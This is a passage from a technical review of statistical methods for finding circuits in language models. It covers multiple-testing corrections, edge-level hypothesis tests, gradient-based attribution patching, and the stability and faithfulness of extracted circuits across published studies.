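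If the larger family's 58 extra entries each had a p-value of 1, every adjusted p-value would grow by a factor of 153/95, or about 1.6. The adjusted value for one test of whether effects carry over from immune tissue to kidney would rise from 0.047 to 0.076.

However, the published register is not fully consistent with a single BH correction. BH never reverses the order of two p-values, but the register lists an adjusted value of 0.011 for a p-value of 0.002 and 0.007 for a p-value of 0.005. If 63 of 95 tests pass, any p-value up to 0.033 should pass, yet the register lists tests at 0.030, 0.031 and 0.032 as not significant. Perhaps Kendiukhov corrected some analyses in separate batches.

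Unlike the edge tracing, the audit includes a held-out test. Of 18 layers, attention in layer 15 best predicted which genes respond when experimenters silence another gene. Kendiukhov repeatedly chose the best layer using four fifths of 280 silenced genes and tested it on the rest. The choice was layer 15 every time, and its small advantage over plain correlation remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 18 layers. Attention did worse than correlation when experimenters activated genes instead of silencing them, so the held-out result did not extend to activation.

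For edges, the choice of family could matter even more. The 56.2 million candidates could form one family, or each source feature could have its own family of 13,824. With one family and 1.39 million discoveries, the BH threshold is 0.0012 for every edge. With separate families, a hub with 2,138 discoveries would have a threshold of 0.0077, more than six times as lenient, and a source with 50 discoveries would have a threshold of 0.0002. Separate families suit questions about a particular feature, but controlling the false discovery rate within each family does not guarantee the same control across the combined graph.

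## Testing each edge of a published circuit

The studies described so far searched for edges among thousands or millions of candidates. Significance tests can also be used to check whether a published circuit, a subgraph that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour, needs all of its edges. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Their candidates are the edges already in a circuit, and the null hypothesis for each edge is that it is needed. This is the reverse of the usual null hypothesis, so rejecting it marks the edge as unnecessary.

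### The change from removing an edge

To run a circuit on its own, Shi and colleagues keep its edges intact and patch every other edge in the model with activations from a corrupted prompt. In their greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". The corrupted prompt replaces 1973 with 1901, so the ending no longer has to be above 73. The score $s$ is the total probability of the endings that fit the original prompt minus that of the endings that don't.

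Removing an edge $e$ from a circuit $C$ means patching that edge as well. The resulting change is

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\,\big|,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the information needed to score the answer, and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge.

Because $\delta$ averages absolute changes, testing it against zero would again reject the null for nearly every edge. The rest of the model also stays corrupted, so backup components outside the circuit cannot compensate. An edge can therefore have a large $\delta$ even if removing it from the intact model would change nothing.

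### Inflated circuits

Ideally, one would compare an edge's $\delta$ with the values for edges known to be unnecessary, but the test is supposed to find those edges, so Shi and colleagues create substitutes. They take a random walk through the model's graph from the input embeddings to the output logits and add that path to the published circuit. They call the result an inflated circuit. Then they remove one of the newly added edges at random and record the change. Repeating this many times gives a reference distribution. Adding a whole path matters because a single added edge might have no route to the output, in which case removing it could not change the output.

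The method assumes that the random paths are useless. If the published circuit is missing important edges, some paths will restore them and produce large changes. The test can tolerate a few such paths because it compares each edge with the 90th percentile of the reference distribution. If 5% of the random paths were important, that percentile would still fall at about the 95th percentile of the useless ones. If more than 10% were important, the cutoff would fall among the important paths, and the test would start to mark useful edges as unnecessary.

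### The reversed null hypothesis

For an edge $e^*$ of a circuit $C^*$, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \mathbb{P}\big(\delta(e^*, C^*) > \delta(e^I, C^I)\big) > q^*,$$

where $C^I$ is a random inflated circuit, $e^I$ is the random edge removed from it, and $q^*$ is 0.9. (This $q^*$ is a quantile and has nothing to do with the level $q$ in BH.) In words, removing the tested edge changes the score more than removing a random added edge does, over 90% of the time.

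Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 random edges for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 for each of the other circuits. For each circuit edge, they counted how many random edges it beat, then used a binomial test to decide whether that count was too low to be consistent with the null hypothesis. They used a significance level of 0.05, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested in the circuit.

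Suppose a circuit has 1,000 edges. An edge exactly at the 90% boundary would beat 9,000 of the 10,000 random edges on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Under Bonferroni, the test marks an edge as unnecessary if it beats fewer than about 8,880 random edges. With no correction, the cutoff would be about 8,950. The BH cutoff always lies between the two, so switching to BH could only change the result for edges that beat between 88.8% and 89.5% of the random ones.

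The correction matters so little because the p-value reflects only the random draw of reference edges, and a researcher can draw as many as computation allows. The test treats each edge's $\delta$ as exact, although Shi and colleagues estimated it from a limited set of prompts. The dataset for the induction circuit has only 40 sequences, and a different 40 could easily change an edge's rank by more than one percentage point. To include this uncertainty, one would have to resample the prompts and recompute every $\delta$.

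The prompts were not held out either. The induction circuit and its 40 sequences come from the same earlier work. The winner's curse therefore gives the circuit's edges an advantage over random ones, so some circuits may pass too easily. Failures are more convincing because they occur despite this advantage.

With the null reversed, a false positive is a needed edge that the test marks as unnecessary, rather than a useless edge on the shortlist, as in a screen. A stricter correction therefore leaves more of the circuit in place, whereas in a screen it shortens the list. Bonferroni suits Shi and colleagues' purpose because they call a whole circuit non-minimal if they reject the null for any of its edges. BH, which would tolerate a small share of needed edges among those marked unnecessary, would suit a researcher who wants to prune a circuit and then test the smaller version.

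Retaining the null does not show that an edge is needed, since a weak test can also retain it for an unneeded edge. With 10 random edges and a circuit of 100 edges, the Bonferroni-corrected test would mark an edge as unneeded only if it beat four or fewer of the random edges. An edge only as strong as the median random edge would go unmarked 62% of the time. With 10,000 random edges this problem nearly disappears, and an edge that passes almost certainly beats at least 88% of the random ones on those prompts. But if the random edges all have a $\delta$ near zero, even an edge with a trivial effect will beat them.

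A claim that an edge is exceptional should rest on rejecting the opposite null hypothesis, that the edge beats at most 90% of random edges. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure across the circuit's edges would then control the expected share of ordinary edges among those declared exceptional.

### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two are synthetic circuits compiled with Tracr, which turns a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known. The induction circuit comes from a two-layer transformer, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in a Python docstring, comes from a four-layer one. The indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small.

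They also ran two tests on each circuit as a whole. The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that the circuit outscores the full model on half of all prompts, within a tolerance of 0.1. The independence test patches the circuit's edges and leaves the rest of the model intact. Its null hypothesis is that the patched model's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores. In all three tests, rejecting the null hypothesis counts against the circuit.

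| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, computing a proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the caption of the paper's results table, a tick means that the test rejected the null, but in the text, retaining the null counts as a pass. The table above follows the text, and the synthetic circuits behave as they should only under that reading. The paper is also inconsistent about the docstring circuit. In the main text, this circuit passes the minimality test, but an appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing and adds that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the random ones.

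The four natural circuits outscored the full model on only 3% to 24% of prompts, so none came close to equivalence. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.67, but with only 40 sequences the test may have been too weak to detect a real dependence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real departures from the null.

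They then removed edges from the circuits one after another, in order of increasing $\delta$. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% in the IOI circuit without making either circuit less faithful to the full model, as measured by the squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's. This is better evidence of redundancy than the single-edge tests, which can mark two interchangeable edges as unnecessary when the circuit needs one of them. However, the paper does not describe using separate prompts to rank the edges and to measure faithfulness, so the two percentages may be somewhat too high.

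A few edges of the docstring circuit were also removable, although the main text counts the circuit as minimal. Shi and colleagues explain that the random edges used as a reference for this circuit all had changes of approximately zero. An edge could therefore be stronger than most of them and still not matter for the task.

A published circuit can fail these tests without being arbitrary. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Researchers had found subgraphs that could reproduce much of the model's behavior on these tasks, but had included unnecessary edges.

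### How circuits change with the input

A circuit that stays faithful after losing half its edges is one of several faithful subgraphs. By 2026, researchers were studying how much the choice among them depends on the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must predict the next word. The words in each prompt come from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. The copying rule is the same in all five conditions.

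The study extracts circuits with ACDC, an automated method that removes an edge if the circuit's output without it stays within a fixed distance of the full model's output. ACDC therefore uses a cutoff on effect size, not a p-value. The study ran it on five Pythia models, with three fresh datasets per condition, and obtained 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, a circuit has about 2,300 of the 80,581 possible edges.

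The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap is 0.366 between circuits from different frequency bands and 0.385 between circuits from the same band but different datasets. Across the five models, this difference ranges from 0.013 to 0.032, and every confidence interval excludes zero. Word frequency therefore affects which edges ACDC selects, but only slightly more than a fresh sample of prompts does.

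Only 1% to 2% of the edges that appear in just one of the five conditions appeared in all three datasets for that condition, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to all five conditions. Such edges may not be specialised for their condition, since noise in the extraction can easily make an edge appear in only one. If ACDC included an edge with probability 0.2 in every condition, independently, that edge would appear in exactly one of the five circuits 41% of the time.

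An intervention gives more direct evidence. The study starts with the core of edges common to all five conditions, adds the edges specific to one condition, and then measures accuracy on every condition. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the edges' own condition.

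This experiment probably did not isolate the single-condition edges, though. In every model, the gain on the edges' own condition matches the entire gap between the core and the full circuit to within about 0.001. We would expect this if the experiment had added all the edges outside the core, including those shared by two, three or four conditions. In another analysis in the same paper, edges present in only one condition add almost nothing, while edges present in at least three recover at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. Neither result suggests that the apparent specialists serve mainly their own frequency band.

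The negative result is informative only if the method can detect specialisation. This was tested on small transformers trained to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, with the first token determining which rule applied. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. In those models, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other.

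The study also shows that a test of edges has to cut the connections a circuit leaves out, because those connections can make the circuit look faithful. In Pythia-1.4b, the core was 12% accurate when the researchers kept only its listed edges. It was 97% accurate when they kept every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start, which the paper describes as the more common practice.

### What the BH correction covered

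*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies BH (at a level of 0.05) only to later tests that compare circuits, frequency bands and models. The catalogue for the copying task has three groups of tests.

| Group | Tests | Examples of what they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 160 | Whether accuracy differs between bands, whether circuits do better on their own band, whether they outperform random edge sets |
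| Structural | 371 | Whether circuits share more edges within a band than between bands, whether some edges recur more often across datasets |
| Representational | 88 | Whether internal activations differ between bands |

The 38 significant functional tests included all six comparisons with random edge sets but only one of the 12 tests of the gap between a circuit's own band and the others. None of the 619 tests checks whether an individual edge has an effect, so the correction doesn't control false edges in any of the 75 circuits. The paper also doesn't state which tests were corrected together as one family.

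The families are clearer in a replication on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The curtains near the scaffold". For each of the five models, the null hypothesis was that circuits do no better on the frequency band they came from than on the other two. The test permuted the three band labels within each of three datasets, which gives 216 arrangements and a smallest possible p-value of 1/216, or about 0.005.

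BH then covered the five p-values, one per model. Only Pythia-410m passed, with an accuracy advantage of 0.019 and an adjusted p-value of 0.023 (5/216). The test's p-values were barely fine-grained enough for a family of five. In a family of 160 with no other small p-values, the same result would have had an adjusted p-value of 0.74.

### How circuits change with the comparison

The rule for comparing two circuits can matter as much as the prompts. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They extracted circuits from an ordinary dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero, then compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each.

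On prompts that both models solved, the overlap was 0.67, or about eight heads in ten. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke the ties in both models by taking heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about half a head on average. The extracted graphs and scores were the same under both tie-breaking methods.

They also compared groups of connections, defined mainly by layer and type of component. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring groups was 0.163, against 0.155 for groups drawn at random with probabilities based on their scores (p = 0.32). This overlap is no evidence of a shared mechanism. It also doesn't establish that the two models share no more than chance would produce, because, as Sheng and Fu point out, failing to reject a null is not a test of equivalence. High overlaps need a random baseline too.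 Extracting a circuit twice from the same model gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse model the random baseline was already 0.75 to 0.77.

### An edge in one circuit but not in another

An edge that appears in only one of two circuits may have nearly the same effect in both conditions. Suppose the cutoff is 0.10, and an edge's estimated effect is 0.11 on one kind of prompt and 0.08 on another, each with a standard error of 0.03. The edge enters only the first circuit, but the difference of 0.03 is 0.7 times its own standard error. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes the same point about its own tests. The advantage in Pythia-410m was significant when the researchers patched with corrupted activations but not when they patched with zeros. A direct comparison of the two methods found no significant difference.

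The edge may also be one of several that carry the same information. ACDC removes edges one at a time, and each removal affects how much the remaining edges seem to matter, so a small change in the prompts can decide which of two equivalent routes survives. An edge's absence from a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends extracting the circuit at least three times, each from a separate dataset, and keeping only the edges that appear in most of the extractions. This removes many unstable edges, but it can also discard two interchangeable routes if neither appears often enough.

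To claim that an edge matters for one behaviour but not another, a researcher would have to patch it on held-out prompts for both behaviours and test the difference between the two effects, applying the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure across all the edges compared this way. Where backup routes are likely, patching groups of edges together would be more informative than patching each edge alone.

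Sheng and Fu carried out a similar intervention on components, ablating those in the circuit for a compound proof but not in the circuits for the single rules it combines. In the sparse model after reinforcement learning, accuracy on the five kinds of compound proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the matching single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. As a group, these components mattered much more for compound proofs than for single-rule proofs. When they ablated smaller subsets and compared them with matched components from the rest of the circuit, the results varied by task.

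## Edges scored by gradients and checked by intervention

ACDC reruns the model for every edge it considers removing, which takes a long time in a large graph. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once. Like the correlations between patch effects in the residual-stream experiment, EAP scores take little compute and help a researcher decide which edges to keep. But EAP scores approximate the patch effect itself, so the researcher can check them by patching.

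### One backward pass for all edges

As before, patching the edge $u \to v$ swaps the sender's output $a_u(x)$ for $a_u(x')$ inside the receiver's input $z_v$. The gradient $\nabla_{z_v} LD(x)$ is the rate at which the logit difference changes with each entry of that input. If this rate stayed constant throughout the patch, the effect of patching would be

$$\hat{e}(u \to v) = \big(a_u(x) - a_u(x')\big) \cdot \nabla_{z_v} LD(x).$$

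The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give all the activations, and one backward pass from the clean run gives all the gradients. Each edge's score is then a dot product of two stored vectors. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 28,512 head-to-head edges on 100 prompt pairs would take about 2.9 million runs, while EAP needs 200 forward and 100 backward passes.

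The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the patched value. Suppose an edge contributes $t$ to its receiver, and the logit difference is $4t - t^2$. On the clean prompt $t$ is 1.5, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. Patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 3.75 to 0, so the true effect is 3.75. But the slope at 1.5 is only 1, so the EAP estimate is 1.5. If the clean value were 2, the slope would be zero, and so would the estimate. If it were slightly above 2, the estimate would have the wrong sign.

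EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over $m$ points between the two prompts:

$$\hat{e}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = \big(a_u(x) - a_u(x')\big) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{z_v} LD\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embedded prompts, which can be mixed because they are vectors. In the example, the slopes at the two ends are 4 and 1. Their average of 2.5 gives an estimate of 3.75, which is exactly right. The method takes about $m$ backward passes per prompt, however many edges the graph has. But mixing the prompts changes every activation in the model at once, so the gradients come from runs in which all the other edges are partly corrupted too. Even a very large $m$ would therefore not generally give the exact effect of patching one edge.

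### Where gradient estimates go wrong

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with real patches in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They mostly scored attention heads instead of edges, but the approximation is the same. Let $\delta$ be the change in a head's activation, $M$ the output score, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to that activation. The true change in the output is

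$$\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

where the first term is the gradient estimate and the remainder $\Phi$ shrinks with the cube of $\delta$. In the example above, the first term is −1.5, the second is −2.25, and there is no remainder.

The second term depends on everything between the patched component and the output. For individual neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with only the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

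The table below gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The corrected estimates add the second-order term, either once for the whole patch or in five smaller steps. The integrated gradients in the last column are computed by moving one head at a time, unlike those in EAP-IG.

| Model and task | Gradient only | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
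|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

In Pythia-410M on IOI, the patch changes the activation so much that a single correction overshoots. On the factual tasks, the last two methods agree with each other to within half a point but still miss the true effects by 40 to 64%. Both should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so their agreement suggests that they have nearly converged and that much of the remaining error comes from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between what the estimates and the reference patches measure.

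Such errors can keep an important head off a shortlist. Head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11), part of GPT-2's IOI circuit, ranks 7th of 144 heads by its true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, which is too small by a factor of 4.4. A shortlist of the top 20 heads by that estimate would have left it out. The second-order correction moves it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang propose flagging unreliable estimates by the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order term. This ratio is 1.5 in the invented example and 1.32 for L4H11. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. According to the study, the correction takes two backward passes for each head on each prompt. Patching a head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so a researcher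 with only a few suspect heads left may as well patch them.

In a two-stage procedure, underestimates do more harm than overestimates, because patching will reveal an overestimated edge on the shortlist, but an underestimated edge never gets tested. Adding prompts won't correct an underestimate if the response flattens similarly on all of them. A significance test on EAP scores also has the wrong null hypothesis for this purpose. The null is that the average estimate is zero, which can be true even when the edge's average effect is large.

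### How much the scores depend on the prompts

EAP scores also vary from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) patched every edge of GPT-2 small on every prompt of an IOI dataset and compared the exact effects with EAP scores. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was typically about half its mean, while the standard deviation of its EAP score often exceeded the mean score. They conclude that this noise makes it risky to identify a stable circuit from a limited sample.

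That is true of a circuit's exact membership, but less so of the claim that an edge has some effect. If an edge's score has a standard deviation across prompts equal to its mean, 100 prompts give a $t$ of 10, and the edge passes almost any correction for multiple tests. The order of two similar edges is much less certain. Suppose their true mean scores are 0.11 and 0.10, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the weaker edge would score higher about a quarter of the time. If the cutoff falls between them, the circuit changes from sample to sample even though both edges have real effects.

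Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset with replacement 100 times and repeated the whole EAP-IG procedure on each resample. They tested the IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between circuits from different resamples was 0.561. It was higher when they instead generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799).

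This difference is odd because bootstrap resamples should vary about as much as new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs and only 15% in the runs with newly generated data. The two sets of runs probably also differed in their prompts or their size, so the averages do not isolate the effect of resampling.

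The averages also combine very different circuits. GPT-2 has an overlap of 1.00 on subject–verb agreement because each circuit is a single edge. The instruction-tuned Llama has an overlap of 0.34 on IOI, but its circuits have only about seven edges and disagree with the model on 69% of prompts, so they explain little of its behavior. The most informative case is GPT-2 on IOI, where the circuits have about 20 edges and disagree with the model on 11% of prompts. Their overlap of 0.67 means two circuits typically share about 16 of their 20 edges.

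The choice of estimator can matter more than the sample. On the same task, plain EAP selected 12 edges, nine of which were among the 20 that EAP-IG selected. A variant that interpolates between activations instead of prompts selected five edges, only one of which was among the 20. All three circuits disagreed with the model on 10 or 11% of prompts, so this measure of error gives no reason to prefer any of them.

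### Filtering edges by the stability of their scores

One response to this noise is to keep only edges whose scores are stable. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, did this for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares methods of finding circuits. They first computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the data. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. In Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, 6.5% did. (Both figures leave out edges with a mean score of practically zero.)

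Nikankin and colleagues treat these sign changes as a symptom of noise, but the percentages are low. An edge with a true mean score of zero would show both signs in ten independent samples 99.8% of the time. If the samples were bootstrap resamples of one dataset, they would share its chance patterns, but the edge would still show both signs about 82% of the time. On either assumption, at most about 11% of GPT-2's edges could have a mean of zero. The other edges have some average effect, at least as EAP-IG estimates it.

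To filter the edges, they draw $\tau = 10$ bootstrap resamples, each as large as the original dataset, and score every edge on each. For edge $e$, they compute the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of the ten scores and form the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}.$$

They keep the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or negative side.

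This interval is too narrow for a claim about new prompts. Each bootstrap score is already an average over the dataset, so $\sigma_e$ is the standard error of the edge's mean score. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ gives the uncertainty from drawing only ten resamples, which shrinks toward zero as the number of resamples grows. With a threshold of zero, roughly 55% of edges with a true mean of zero would pass, instead of the 5% that a 95% interval implies. With enough resamples, nearly all of them would pass. A higher threshold removes more edges, but the filter then selects mainly by effect size.

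Dropping the $\sqrt{\tau}$ would correct the interval, but the filter still wouldn't control the false discovery rate, because it doesn't adjust for the number of edges. EAP-IG scores each edge on every prompt, so a researcher could instead run a t-test on each edge's scores and apply BH to the p-values, without resampling. These tests would still only assess the average gradient estimate, which can be stable but wrong, as it probably is for L4H11.

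Whether the filter helps on the MIB benchmark depends on whether the goal is a circuit that performs well or one that matches the full model. MIB plots the share of the model's task performance that circuits retain as their size increases, and computes two scores from the curve. The first is the area under the curve, which increases with performance, even beyond the full model's. The second is the area between the curve and a perfect match with the model, so lower is better. On the validation data, filtering raised the first score by 1% to 16% in all six combinations of model and task. But it worsened the second in four of the six, including Qwen-2.5 on IOI, where it rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

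For the final comparison, Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with an optimiser that finds the highest-scoring connected set of edges of a given size. The combination improved the performance score on the test data in four of the six settings. In GPT-2, the gain was 8.4% on the validation data but only 0.6% on the test data. They chose the combination using the validation data, so the winner's curse may explain part of the drop.

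### Testing the forty strongest edges

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) tested gradient-scored edges individually. They trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct activations averaged over each conversation turn, rather than on per-token activations. They then built graphs in which each node is a feature in one turn at one of four layers. For comparison, they built graphs from ordinary per-token features and from a nested autoencoder that learns both kinds.

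The weight of an edge from feature $A$ to a feature $B$ in a later layer is

$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,\big(\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t\big),$$

where $T_A$ is the set of tokens in the source turn, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the activation of $A$ at token $t$, and $\hat{d}_A$ is the unit vector that represents $A$ in the residual stream. The gradient $g_t$ measures how $B$'s average pre-activation, its value before the autoencoder decides which features are active, responds to the stream at token $t$.

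For each graph, Der and colleagues took the 40 edges with the highest weights. They added $\hat{d}_A$ to the stream at every token of the source turn and measured the change in $B$'s pre-activation. They used 300 held-out conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns, and three types of autoencoder, which makes 36,000 interventions.

The measured change had the same sign as the weight almost 100% of the time on average for all three feature types, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. The rank correlation between weights and measured changes was highest for per-token features, and the linear correlation was highest for nested ones. Turn-averaged features had weaker but significant correlations, which Der and colleagues attribute to the loss of token-level detail. The correlations fell as conversations got longer, probably because the first-order approximation omits more higher-order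 effects.

Even perfect gradients would not give a correlation of 1 in this test. The weight includes the source feature's activation and averages over the turn, while the intervention adds the same unit vector at every token regardless of activation. For turn-averaged features, the predicted change is the weight multiplied by $|T_A|$ and divided by the activation, a factor that differs between edges. The correlations may therefore understate how accurate the gradients are. Comparing signs avoids this problem for these features because the factor is always positive. However, the signs may be easy to predict, because gradients describe small changes. If a unit vector is small compared with a feature's usual activation, adding it is a less demanding test than removing the feature.

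The conversations were new to the autoencoders, but Der and colleagues tested each edge in the same conversation where they found it. The experiment therefore shows how well gradients predict the result of an intervention on that conversation. It doesn't show whether an edge found in one conversation has an effect in another, which an evaluation split is meant to test. It also measures the effect on the target feature, not on the model's answer.

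Testing only the 40 strongest edges leaves out most of the graph. With about 128 active features per turn in each layer, a two-turn conversation has roughly 300,000 possible edges and a six-turn conversation about two million. A gradient is most likely to get the sign right on the strongest edges, because only a large error can reverse the sign of a large weight. The experiment gives no error rate for the weaker edges in a typical graph. The graph for one of the paper's case studies, a 14-turn conversation, still has about 110,000 edges after pruning.

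It also can't detect edges like L4H11's, which have a small estimate but a large effect. And because the selected weights cover only the top of the range, their correlation with the measured changes may differ from the correlation across the whole graph.

Sampling edges across the range of weights would address these problems without more computation. Testing ten edges from each of four weight bands in each of 300 conversations would give 3,000 interventions per band for each type of autoencoder. The lowest band would show how often the screen misses a large effect, and the bands near the cutoff would show how often it keeps an edge that does almost nothing.

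### When the more faithful circuit is the worse one

After selecting edges, researchers usually replace the signals on all the remaining edges and score how faithful the circuit is to the full model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether this score identifies the better of two equal-sized circuits.

They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a method that learns which edges to keep by optimisation. The tasks were four in pretrained models (IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and predicting the letters of acronyms) and ten in small models built to contain a known circuit. Each method ran with 30 random seeds per task and 100 discovery prompts per seed. A separate set of 100 validation prompts provided the faithfulness scores. Another 100 test prompts provided a measure of behaviour, which was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the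 intact model. (For greater-than, it was how often the circuit completed the year correctly.)

On this measure, integrated gradients were clearly better than plain gradients for IOI. EAP-IG circuits agreed with GPT-2 on 98.1% of test prompts on average, compared with 90.5% for EAP circuits and 99.0% for the published circuit. In one of the constructed models, agreement was 100% for EAP-IG and 25.8% for EAP. No two of the 30 EAP-IG circuits for IOI were the same, but on average they still reproduced nearly all of the model's answers.

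Geng and colleagues then compared pairs of circuits from the same method and task. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score on the validation prompts had the worse behaviour on the test prompts. The faithfulness score was the negative KL divergence, which is higher when the circuit's output probabilities are closer to the model's. The table shows the share of misranked pairs in the four pretrained-model tasks for three ways of replacing the outside signals. The figures in brackets are the average loss in behaviour among misranked pairs, in percentage points.

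| Method | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

A circuit can closely match a model's probabilities and still give a different answer. Suppose a model chooses between two names and always gives its preferred name a probability of 55%. One circuit gives that name 49%, so its top choice is always the other name. Another gives it 95%, so its top choice always matches the model's. The KL divergence is 0.007 for the first circuit and 0.69 for the second, so the faithfulness score favours the first.

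The replacement signals can also change how the circuit itself works, which Geng and colleagues call context distortion. For example, a head in the circuit may rely on a steady signal from a component outside the circuit. If the researcher sets that signal to zero, the head receives an input it never gets in normal use, and its output may change completely. A circuit without that head would be unaffected and could score higher.

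The figures in the first column are less alarming than they look. The validation and test measures both use signals from other prompts, so they differ only in the metric and the particular prompts. Each percentage point lost is one of the 100 test prompts, and the average losses in this column are all below two points. Many of these pairs are probably near-ties that another 100 prompts could reverse.

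Zeros are more of a problem. Among circuits from the same method, faithfulness under zeros was little better than chance at picking the one that behaved better with signals from other prompts. It misranked 38% to 44% of pairs, with ties counted in the total, while a coin toss would misrank half of the pairs that are not tied.

The largest average loss, 11.75 points, applies only to misranked pairs of Edge-SP circuits under zeros in the four pretrained-model tasks. The acronym task probably accounts for much of it. Edge-SP found 30 different acronym circuits, which make up a quarter of its pairs and agreed with the model on only 33% of test prompts on average. EAP found six, which make up about 1% of its pairs and agreed with the model on 84% of test prompts on average. The two methods' losses are therefore not directly comparable.

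To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from all 14 tasks. In each pair, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score on both the validation and the test prompts, though its behaviour was at least half a point worse. They then restored the intact model's signals on random subsets of the edges outside the circuits, trying up to 50 subsets per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one subset reversed the ranking on both the validation and the test prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside edges was enough.

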